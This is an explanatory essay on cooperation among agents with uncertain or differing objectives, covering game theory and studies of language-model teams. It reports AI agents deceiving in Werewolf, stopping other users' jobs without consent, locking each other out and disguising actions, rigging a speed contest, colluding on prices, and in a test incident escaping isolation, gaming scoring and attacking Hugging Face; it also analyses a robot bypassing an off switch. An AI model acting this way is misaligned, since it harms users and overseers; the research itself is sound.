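|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained with another agent | 10.2 | 57.1 |

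The average trust score beforehand was 68.6. Everyone finished the task with the language models, but four of the five gave up on the trained policy. With so few participants, the difference between 5.2 and 6.4 steps is weak evidence that inferring the goal helped.

The trained policy's failure is more convincing because it also occurred in simulation. Two such policies succeeded together in all ten trials, but one paired with a language model failed in all ten. Like the Hanabi agents that learned through self-play, they had learned to work with each other but not with unfamiliar teammates.

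### Whether the robot has the human's reward

All these games assume that the robot's objective is to maximise the human's reward. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes this a design principle, writing that the machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. The assistance game shows what follows if designers achieve this, but not how they can achieve it.

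Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their model with economic models of employers and employees, in which employees have their own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the human knowing something the machine does not, because anyone who could write down the right reward function could program it in. Their argument is reasonable for a planner that maximises whatever function its designer gives it, but a trained system may have learned to pursue something else.

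In the off-switch example, suppose the robot receives the human's payoff plus a bonus, b, whenever its action goes ahead. A harmful action is worth b − 4 to the robot. If b is below 4, the robot still prefers to let the human stop it, so deference does not require exactly equal payoffs. If b is 5, waiting is worth 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.75 and acting at once is worth 7, so the robot bypasses the switch. Learning more about what the human wants would not change its choice, because even an action it knew to be harmful would be worth 1 to it.

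In the Minecraft experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues knew the plan of each training house, so they could supply the common reward themselves by rewarding both players for every correct block. They also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks, to give it clearer feedback, but they warn that this could be dangerous. If ten correct blocks remain, an assistant with the common reward gains 10 whoever places them, while one rewarded only for its own work gains 10 only if it places them all. Both have reason to learn which house the human wants, but the second can also gain by keeping the human from building it.

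## When a teammate may have a different objective

In an assistance game, the robot doesn't know what the human wants, but both players know that they want the same thing. Many partners don't know even that. A delivery robot that meets another company's robot in a corridor may have to decide whether to rely on it without knowing the other robot's objective.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The robot's best action depends on its teammate's payoffs, which it can only estimate. It also depends on what the teammate believes about the robot's payoffs, on what the teammate thinks the robot believes about the teammate's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations. He thought this endless series was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress on games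 whose players don't know each other's payoffs.

Harsanyi solved this by imagining that the game begins with a lottery that gives each player a type. A player's type determines their payoffs and what they know about the others. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each player sees only their own type. In Harsanyi's example of two firms that compete on price, one pair of random draws sets the firms' costs, and another pair sets how much each firm learns about its rival's costs. From the odds and its own type, a firm can work out its beliefs about its rival, about its rival's beliefs, and so on, so it doesn't need a separate guess for each level.

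The method assumes that all the players' beliefs come from the same odds, although Harsanyi later extended it to players whose beliefs do not. A team is the special case in which all the players have the same payoffs in every possible draw.

### When to stop trusting a partner

Suppose an agent can either rely on a partner or work alone. Working alone earns 2. Relying on the partner earns 10 if the partner shares the agent's objective and −20 if it does not. If p is the probability that the partner shares the objective, relying on it is worth

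10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

This is more than 2 when p is above 22/30, or about 0.733.

Suppose p starts at 0.8, so that relying on the partner is worth 4. The partner then takes an unexplained detour. A partner with the same objective does this half the time, and a partner with a different one does it 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, p falls to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40/0.58 ≈ 0.69.

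Relying on the partner is now worth only about 0.7, so the agent should work alone, even though the partner probably shares its objective. If the partner had not taken the detour, p would have risen to 0.40/0.42, or about 0.95, and relying on it would have been worth about 8.6. An agent that watches before it decides expects 0.58 × 2 + 0.42 × 8.57 = 4.76, compared with 4 for an agent that decides at once.

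Watching helps only if the two kinds of partner behave differently. A partner can hide its objective by taking detours exactly half the time, which keeps p at 0.8 whatever the agent sees.

### How doubt separates agents that agree

Watching a teammate before relying on it can do harm when both agents do it. Suppose two agents have a common reward of 10 if they rely on each other and 2 otherwise. Each puts the probability that the other shares its objective at 0.8, and would get −20 from relying on a partner with a different objective. If they decide without watching first, both can rely on each other and earn 10.

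Now suppose each agent first sees whether the other takes a detour, and blocked paths force each agent, independently, to take a detour half the time. An agent that sees a detour works alone, and the agent that took it knows this and works alone too. They rely on each other only when neither takes a detour, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average reward for two agents that share an objective falls from 10 to 4. Even when partners with a different objective are included, each agent expects 3.38 if both watch, compared with 4 if neither does.

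Even a small doubt about the other side's objective can also prevent cooperation. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that each decide whether to buy new weapons. Nearly every government would most like neither side to arm, but would rather arm if it expects the other to. Governments differ in how inclined they are to arm, and a tiny fraction would arm whatever the other did. Baliga and Sjöström show that, for some distributions of these inclinations, there is only one equilibrium, and an arms race is certain in it.

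The same thing can happen to agents choosing whether to work together. Suppose two agents get 10 each if they rely on each other, and an agent gets −20 if it relies on one that works alone. Working alone earns s, which only the agent itself knows and which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 10.2. Only the 2 percent of agents with s above 10 would always rather work alone. But their existence affects all the others:

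1. The chance that a partner will cooperate is at most 0.98, so relying on it is worth at most 30 × 0.98 − 20 = 9.4. Agents with s above 9.4 therefore work alone too, which makes 8 percent.
2. The chance is now at most 0.92, and relying on a partner is worth at most 7.6. This makes 26 percent of agents work alone.
3. The chance is at most 0.74, and relying on a partner is worth at most 2.2. This makes 80 percent.
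4. The chance is at most 0.2, and relying on a partner is worth at most −14, so everyone works alone.

Two agents with s = 3 will each settle for 3 instead of the 10 they could have had, because there are agents at every level in between. If the other 98 percent of agents all had s = 3, they could safely rely on a partner, and doing so could be worth 9.4 to them. Baliga and Sjöström make the same contrast with a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, which has only "greedy" states and "security seekers". In that model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

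Talking can stop the spread, even though every government wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the most aggressive governments and the ordinary ones both send a peaceful message. Those in between care most about matching the other side's choice, so they send a hostile message, which leaves no doubt about what the other side will do. If governments that always arm are rare enough, these messages reduce the probability of an arms race from 1 to almost 0. But in another equilibrium, everyone ignores the messages.

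### Strangers whose goals overlap

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork try to build agents that can work with teammates they have never met. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and the formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. Most researchers in the field study how an unfamiliar teammate will behave and assume that it has the same objective as the agent. In *ReCollab* (2025), for example, both agents receive the same reward, and a teammate's "type" is a way of behaving, which the agent tries to identify quickly so that it can respond well.

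Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, drop the common reward. An agent in their model should pursue a goal only if it values the goal and can either reach it alone or find a teammate who also values it. In symbols, the worthwhile goals are

G\* = G(own) ∩ (G(teammates) ∪ G(solo)).

Teammates may share all, some or none of the agent's goals. Each agent gives off a noisy signal of what it wants.

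In one of the two test games, agents can earn a reward of 1 by meeting at a grid corner they value, or 0.2 by going to the centre alone. They can't leave a square once they have chosen it. Going to a valued corner is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner will come is above 0.2. In the other game, agents gather three kinds of fruit, and some pieces take two agents to pick.

The researchers' method, GRILL, first learns to reach goals by imitating recorded agents, then learns by trial and error which goal to choose. They compared it with a general-purpose learning algorithm and two methods that model teammates. In the corner game, all the methods did about equally well when goals overlapped. When goals did not overlap, every method sometimes sent the agent to a corner where nobody would join it, and the general-purpose algorithm chose the right square less than 30 percent of the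 time. In the fruit game, GRILL earned more than the other methods at every level of overlap and chose worthwhile goals over 90 percent of the time, but it missed slightly more opportunities to cooperate.

In the fruit game, a version of GRILL that also learned to predict its teammate's actions earned 5.5 percent more when the signals were clear, 95 percent more when they were very noisy, and 143 percent more when there were none. So watching what a teammate does is most useful when its goals are hard to see. The experiments used only one teammate at a time, and relying on the wrong one did nothing worse than waste effort.

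In an earlier study, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the cooking game Overcooked with partners whose preferences were hidden. In one kitchen the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more points. Agents that had trained only with partners who maximised the score learned to make only onion soup. When a partner insisted on tomatoes, these agents put onions in the same pot and spoiled the soup.

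Yu and colleagues generated random preferences about events such as picking up an onion, and trained a partner to satisfy each set. They then trained an agent to maximise the score with a mixture of these partners and ordinary ones. With a scripted partner that only added tomatoes, the agent averaged 277.9 points, while agents trained by three other methods averaged between 15.6 and 23.3. With human players who preferred onions, it scored 340.3, and the others scored between 325.1 and 343.7. Training with unusual partners therefore lowered the agent's score little, if at all, when its partner had ordinary preferences.

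The agent still tried to maximise the score rather than adopt its partner's tastes, and the best way to do this was to work around what the partner insisted on. Yu and colleagues also prove that every fixed way of behaving is consistent with some hidden reward, so a partner who always picks tomatoes may want them or may just have a habit.

### Indifferent and hostile teammates

An indifferent teammate pursues its own payoff and affects the team's only as a side effect, while a hostile one gains when the team does badly. This difference affects whether an agent should trust its teammate. In the trust example, suppose that a partner with a different objective is merely indifferent, so that relying on it earns 0 instead of −20. Relying on the partner is then worth 10p, which is more than 2 whenever p is above 0.2, so an agent whose belief had fallen to 0.69 should still cooperate.

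A bad result is weak evidence that a teammate is hostile. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) took an Overcooked agent that scored 240 with its usual partner, searched for a partner it would do badly with, and found one with which it scored 4.6. The new partner's behaviour would have been the best choice with some other teammate. But it tried to move counterclockwise around the kitchen while the original agent tried to move clockwise, so each kept waiting for the other to get out of the way.

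Self-interested teammates can also reduce one another's gains. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents learned to cooperate in groups of six, of whom up to four might be free riders. A lone free rider gained the most. With two or more, the advantage of free riding almost disappeared because fewer agents were producing anything to take. Saboteurs would not have this problem, since they do not need the others to succeed.

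### One changed objective in a game of Werewolf

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) tested both selfish and hostile teammates with language models playing Werewolf, a game in which a village team of six tries to find and exile two werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, and each day the survivors debate and vote in secret. The village includes a Seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player.

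The researchers changed one player's objective to either its own survival (selfish) or its team's defeat (hostile). They tested four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective. When everyone kept their original objective, the village won about 71 percent of games. One selfish villager, Seer or Doctor lowered that rate by about 14 percentage points on average. But the drop was statistically significant in only one of the 12 combinations of model and village role, so the evidence that selfish players do harm is fairly weak. With a hostile player, the drop was significant in all 12 combinations. A hostile Seer did the most damage, lowering the win rate by up to 57 points.

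The one significant result for a selfish player came from a Doctor played by Qwen 3.5 27B. This Doctor protected itself 38 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent under the original objective and 17 percent under the hostile one. Selfish players did not survive significantly more often, so they could hurt the team without clearly helping themselves.

The other players rarely noticed. When the researchers asked them twice a day whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different objective, they answered "no" more than 90 percent of the time. The changed players' private reasoning differed clearly from that of loyal players, and hostile players voted differently, but the changed players' public statements sounded much like those of loyal players. In the trust calculation, a statement that both kinds of partner are equally likely to make leaves p unchanged.

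Public speech contained some clues. Selfish Seers revealed their role in about 20 percent of their statements, compared with 36 percent for loyal Seers. But a difference in averages over many games is hard to spot in a single game, especially when two players are supposed to be lying.

### What caution costs a loyal team

An agent that always plans for the worst will never rely on its partner in the trust example. Compared with relying on the partner, this earns 22 more if the partner has a different objective but 8 less if the partner shares the agent's objective. When p is 0.95, it lowers the agent's expected payoff from 8.5 to 2. Language models can face a similar trade-off. Fauchard and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety instructions protected groups of models from attack but weakened their collaboration by reducing trust.

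Training with a worst-case partner can also stop an agent from learning. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. In a version of it, an agent chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. Each earns 1 if they choose A and C or B and D, loses 1 if the partner chooses E, and earns nothing otherwise. A partner trained to lower the agent's reward always chooses E, so the agent loses 1 whether it chooses A or B.

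Lauffer and colleagues instead require the opponent's policy to be a best reply to some possible teammate. This rules out E, which is never a best reply. The opponent now chooses D if the agent favours A and C if the agent favours B, so the agent learns to choose A and B half the time each. This guarantees an average of 0.5 with any partner that avoids E. But the agent gets only 0.5 with a loyal partner that always chooses C, even though always choosing A would earn 1.

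The researchers then tested this restriction in a game about collecting matching coins. Three methods trained agents with unrestricted opponents. Agents from two of these methods scored 0 in every test, and agents from the third never scored above 0.50. One kind of agent trained with restricted opponents scored at least 0.84 against two restricted attacks, while agents trained by ordinary self-play fell to 0.16 against one of those attacks. Every agent scored 0 against an unrestricted saboteur, which could refuse to collect coins.

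Agents may not need to be equally cautious towards every teammate. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extends the Dec-POMDP by giving each agent a type in Harsanyi's sense, either loyal or "Byzantine", a computer science term for a component that may do anything, including the most harmful thing possible. Earlier methods either treated every teammate as hostile or prepared one policy for all the possible traitors. Li and colleagues' agents use what they have seen to estimate which teammate might be a traitor, and cooperate with the rest.

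The researchers tested the method in a matrix game, a foraging game and a small StarCraft battle, with a trained adversary controlling one agent. In all three, the method came close to the highest reward possible under attack. When the adversary controlled no agent, it did about as well as a standard method with no defence. However, the agents had trained for exactly this threat, in which the adversary controlled a single agent that stayed the same throughout the game.

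Li and colleagues prove that their approach eventually does at least as well as a single policy for all types, because beliefs converge on the truth. But a traitor can behave well for a long time before it attacks. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which an attacker sees the plan and can secretly replace the actions of the agents it controls. The team sees only its own plan, the state and the reward.

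For example, suppose Robot 1 chooses between two routes each day and an attacker controls Robot 2. Both routes earn 1 unless Robot 2 attacks, in which case one route still earns 1 and the other earns 0. After a thousand days without an attack, Robot 1 still does not know which route is safe. Sun and Wang prove that for every learning method, there is a case like this in which the reward the method can guarantee falls short of the best possible guarantee by an average of at least 1/2 per round. If Robot 2 attacked every day, Robot 1 could learn from the lost rewards which route to take.

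## What happens in teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents often fail even when no member is working against the team. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures by the agents' goals and by how the system is supposed to behave. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation between agents that should be acting independently, such as competing sellers.

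Researchers can look for miscoordination and conflict by comparing a team with a baseline in which a single agent does the whole task or serves all the users. A planner can treat a team as one agent when its members share a reward and see the same things. If real teams acted like one agent, they would do about as well as the baseline.

Many teams of language-model agents do worse than a single agent. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents with a shared goal did much worse together than one agent with the same total workload, although it tested models that are now out of date. Teams do better when their members don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and share their findings on a forum. In the code that both methods covered, this team found about as many flaws per token as agents that searched alone. When one agent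 missed something, it did not damage the others' work.

### One goal and nine agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and none had a conflicting goal. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders worked in a shared folder but could not message one another.

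In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test set, which had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 percent of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. With a budget of $1,000 per patient, a program can treat only 14 patients and so catch at most half of the cases.

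In a second task, the agents wrote a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. Half the articles were false, and the false ones tended to be more popular. The agents were instructed to recommend almost no false articles and to get more views than any selection could get.

The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases that the program catches, or the percentage of recommended articles that are true. The table shows how far the team's score was from the single agent's, in percentage points:

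| Model | Sepsis | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore cannot use tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another task, to predict how a team will behave.

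The instructions did not say how to weigh lives against money, so the agents had two shared goals but no single payoff to maximise. Programs with lower safety scores generally cost less to run. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because, they argue, it shows how a fully informed and well-trained decision-maker would balance the two goals. Someone who cared more about cost could argue that the savings justify the team's lower safety scores, though that is hard to defend when each missed case is a death.

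### Why nobody checked the whole program

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would act if alone fail to act in a group. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this effect in 1968 among bystanders to emergencies.

The researchers had a language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it miss sepsis cases, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams than with a single agent, even though each team had nine agents that could have done them. Some agents that saw the problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

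Keeping to an assigned part is often sensible, since rewriting other agents' work without permission can do harm. But if every agent keeps to its own part, none checks the whole program.

A common reward does not prevent agents from duplicating work or leaving it undone. Suppose that testing a program adds 10 to the reward of a team of nine agents, and that each agent that runs the test subtracts 1. The best plan is for exactly one agent to run it, for a total of 9. If nothing distinguishes the agents, their best strategy is for each to run the test with probability 1/4. There is then a 7.5 percent chance that nobody runs it, more than two agents run it on average, and the expected total is 7. Naming one agent in advance brings the total back to 9 without changing any agent's objective.

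Agents that run on the same model can be very hard to tell apart. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started working on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name.

### Why a safety lead worked and review did not

The most successful remedies also singled out one agent. In some teams, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In others, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Some teams used both remedies.

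The table shows how many points each arrangement added to an ordinary team's safety score on the sepsis task, with the five models taken together. The last column shows how much of the gain remained after the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain not explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
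| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

A safety lead seems to work mainly by ensuring that someone tests and repairs the program. The document hardly changed how often agents tested, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. The two remedies therefore complement each other, and only the combination reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. A lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

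The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so there is good evidence that the arrangements caused the gains in the middle column. The explanation for the gains is less certain because the researchers only observed whether agents tested the program and did not control it. On the news task, testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 16 percent of the gap, a share that could have been due to chance.

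Review did not reliably help, whether it was done by separate reviewers, by the manager, or by coders reviewing one another. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. A reviewer's job was still to approve one coder's part or send it back, so no reviewer was responsible for making the finished program safe.

Another version told every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw, but this did not close the gap either. Each coder had much the same duty as a safety lead but could still expect one of the other seven to carry it out.

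The researchers found a similar pattern in ten consulting tasks, some of them ethically dubious. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, while teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones. Most of the other models showed smaller gaps. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

### One agent for each user

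In many shared workspaces, each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies this case in 77 scenarios, 74 of which make up the MAMUBench benchmark. It compares a single coordinator agent that serves all the users with teams in which each user has their own agent.

In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight. The jobs share a budget of tokens that is too small for all of them, and each researcher explains only their own jobs and deadlines. The score is the value of the finished work, as a percentage of the most that the budget allows:

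| Model | Coordinator | Team that can communicate | Team that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Teams wasted tokens on work they never finished. Some jobs earn nothing until a whole stage is complete, so a team that splits a budget of 100 tokens evenly between two such stages, each needing 100, finishes neither.

Many agents in larger teams also did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger teams had different scenarios, so their size may not explain the whole drop. Agents that share a resource without a plan can also act too much. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had no other way to coordinate sent 2.4 million requests to a shared job queue, which accepted 117 of them.

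Some agents made room for their own users' jobs by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher. A planner who maximizes everyone's total payoff may be right to stop a less valuable job, but the user who loses the job has not agreed to that objective and gets nothing in return.

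Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 points. When Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams serving 4 or 8 users beat the coordinator, but teams serving 16 did not.

### When a leader is not enough

A second set of scenarios shows that appointing a lead can also backfire. Four users each want an agent to fix a fault in a shared program before a release deadline. Each fix must pass automatic tests, but there isn't enough machine time to test all four. In one scenario, the tests need 130 minutes but only 105 are available, so the best plan leaves out the least important fix.

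Averaged over three scenarios, teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 92 and 93 percent for coordinators. The coordinators nearly always merged the fixes in order of value, while for teams this was true of fewer than half the pairs of fixes. In the hardest scenario, which had only one testing machine, the results were:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
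|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Ordinary team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with written principles and no lead | 81% | 58% |
| Team that knows the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team that knows the order and to drop the last fix | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a lead, the order and the instruction to drop the last fix | 95% | 96% |

A lead agent without guidance made the results worse, but agents that knew the priorities could do very well without a lead. The researchers ran the versions with a stated order only four or five times per scenario, so the differences between those versions are uncertain.

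The teams that beat the coordinator knew the official order of priority, and the coordinator did not. Likewise, only the lead in the token experiment was told to rank jobs by value. These results show that a well-instructed team can do better than an ordinary coordinator, but not that it would beat a coordinator with the same instructions.

### Missing facts or different aims

The members' different objectives may not be the only cause of the teams' results, because a coordinator differs from a team in other ways. It has every user's request in one context (the text a model can draw on at one time), and it doesn't have to predict what other agents will do. Even agents with a common reward can do much worse without these advantages, as the Dec-Tiger agents do when they cannot share what they hear.

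A third set of scenarios helps separate the effect of missing facts from that of different objectives. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeds if it books the urgent patient in time and reschedules the routine patient who has to move. In the teams, each caller has a separate agent. Patients sometimes give all the relevant facts in one call and sometimes over several.

The agents serve the same people in both versions, so a change in the gap between coordinator and team should mainly reflect the way the facts arrive. The table shows how many percentage points higher the coordinator's success rate was:

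| Model | All facts in one call | Facts spread over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the gap appears only when the facts are spread out, so different objectives explain little of it. Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max have a gap of around 10 points even when each patient gives all the facts at once.

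For about 80 percent of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed in the version with several calls, some agent eventually knew everything relevant. As in the hidden-profile tests, having the facts was not enough, and the agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. By contrast, for more than half of the patients whom Sonnet 5 teams failed, no single agent ever had all the facts.

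Agents did not always do better when they could message one another. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5 percent of the time with messaging and 81.0 percent without it, although agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes.

Better instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. The instructions were to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts learned through other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Each agent still served its own patient, so agents with separate users can still do well as a team. Coordinators without these instructions succeeded 84.3 and 74.2 percent of the time, respectively.

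When personal assistants placed a group order or made a booking together, one user's particular request often reached the agent responsible for the final step too late. Coordinators fulfilled this request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as teams did. In nearly every team run that reached a final order or booking, someone had sent the request to the responsible agent, but the message was in that agent's context in time in only 47 to 67 percent of those runs.

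Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed episodes. With no changes, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5 percent of the reruns. Allowing only a lead to place the order barely changed the rate, which was 47.4 percent. The rate rose to 73.1 percent when the software stopped an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages.

Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, these failures count as conflict because the users have different goals. But an unread message can also ruin the plans of a team with a common reward. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by separately listing risk factors, such as unequal information, that can lead to either miscoordination or conflict. Researchers could measure the effect of the objectives themselves by giving every team member all the requests and varying only whom each member serves.

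### Instructions that cannot all be followed

The users in *Worse Together* could often find a useful compromise. Anthropic created a sharper conflict by giving three copies of the same model incompatible instructions. Each copy had to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

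Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid each other's work, locked each other out and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Unlike the hostile players in Werewolf, they had no instructions to harm others.

Episodes could end by force, when one of the three agents shut the others out, or by passivity, when all but one gave up. They could also end in a truce that all three accepted, or remain unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

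All the models had the same set of incompatible instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain why some kept fighting and others agreed to a truce. Anthropic suggests that agents did better when they considered what the others were trying to do. Agents that reached a truce often recognised that the others were following different orders, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. But more capable models were not always more restrained. In some episodes, Mythos agents locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

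Suppose each agent earns 1 if the server ends up in its language and 0 otherwise. The total payoff is 1 whichever of the three languages wins, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Fighting can only delay the result or prevent it. The agents would do better to choose a language by a fair draw, which would give each an expected payoff of 1/3, or to ask the people who gave the instructions to decide.

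Anthropic does not report a single-agent baseline for this experiment. One agent given all three instructions would see the contradiction before starting work, so some of the fighting may have occurred because the agents did not know each other's instructions.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which programming language ran fastest and let the winner keep the server. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When it won, the others accepted the result, which ended the conflict. They stopped following their users' instructions, although those users had never agreed to be bound by the contest.

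### Cooperation that operators did not want

Agents can also cooperate when they are meant to compete. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, with each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched prices by watching a public list. This is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the sellers gained at the expense of buyers who would have benefited from competition.

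A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible, and they worked together to find ways to fool the scoring system. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scoring worked. The case shows that agents can agree on a goal that their operators reject.

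These agents had separate tasks and no common reward, but some gave up the chance to complete their own task to help the group. They tried experiments that could end their run or make their task impossible, and other agents learned from the results. Agents that organised the work looked for volunteers with little time left and sometimes put strong pressure on them.

Suppose an agent has a chance q of passing its own task, but could give up that task to run an experiment that would raise the chances of 200 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The experiment would add 0.2 passes on average. An agent that values every pass equally should therefore volunteer if q is below 0.2, while an agent that cares only about its own task should refuse if q is above 0.

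Some agents did reason in this way. One hesitated to give up its remaining time but decided to go ahead because the result would be valuable to many others and its own chances were already poor. Another cancelled its experiment because it judged that the group would learn too little to justify the risk of ruining its own task.

Many volunteers believed that the scoring system would disqualify them anyway. For them, q was close to 0, so even an agent that cared only about its own task would have had little to lose by volunteering. Their decisions are weak evidence that they valued the group's success as much as their own. Better evidence comes from agents that did extra work or took risks for the others while they still expected to pass.

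METR noticed no agents trying to free ride on the others' efforts, but the investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the records and could have missed some. Unlike the partners in Holmström's model, some of these agents accepted private losses to help the group.

Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to work under another agent's direction. Such training can make a team easier to coordinate, but Anderson argues that agents that readily defer to a group are also more likely to collude on a large scale. Training agents to stick to their own tasks could make them harder to recruit into collusion, but it could also make them less willing to stop fighting over a server.
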